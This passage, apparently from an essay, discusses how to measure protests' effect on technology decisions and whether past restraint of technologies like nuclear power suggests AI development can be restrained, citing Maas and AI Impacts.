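At first the author calculated these figures by subtracting the chance that the decision would have happened without protest from 100 per cent. A commenter objected that an event can happen without having been certain to happen. If a decision had a 60 per cent chance without protest, the original method would attribute 40 percentage points to protest. But if protest raised the chance only to 70 per cent, its effect was 10 points, and if the chance stayed at 60, protest had no effect, even though the decision went ahead. The author accepted this and redefined the effect as the difference between the chances with and without protest.

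The corrected measure still needs careful interpretation. In the 70 per cent example, given that the decision happened and assuming protest never backfires, the probability that protest was needed is 10 divided by 70, or about 14 per cent. Nobody can observe the chance of a decision with protest or without it, so both have to come from judgement, which is why the ranges in the table are so wide. The estimate for Harvard, for instance, relies largely on timing, because the university shelved the flight within weeks of a public letter against it.

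Another commenter thought that such lists miss some successes, because a protest that wins quickly leaves little record and the technology it defeated soon looks like a bad idea anyway. The same could be true of AI, since nobody will list a product that a company quietly drops after its staff object.

Maas argues that the older cases should make people less pessimistic about restraining AI, and AI Impacts expects social norms to be able to constrain AI as they have constrained other technologies, but neither thinks it will be easy. Maas notes that governments found it easier to abandon projects that had one owner and would earn nothing for years, whereas AI has many developers and already makes money. AI Impacts adds that an inspector can recognise a half-built nuclear plant but may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. The amount of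 restraint needed may also differ. Preventing half of all nuclear plants would halve the danger if each plant adds a similar risk, but preventing half of all powerful AI systems might achieve very little if a single one could endanger everyone.
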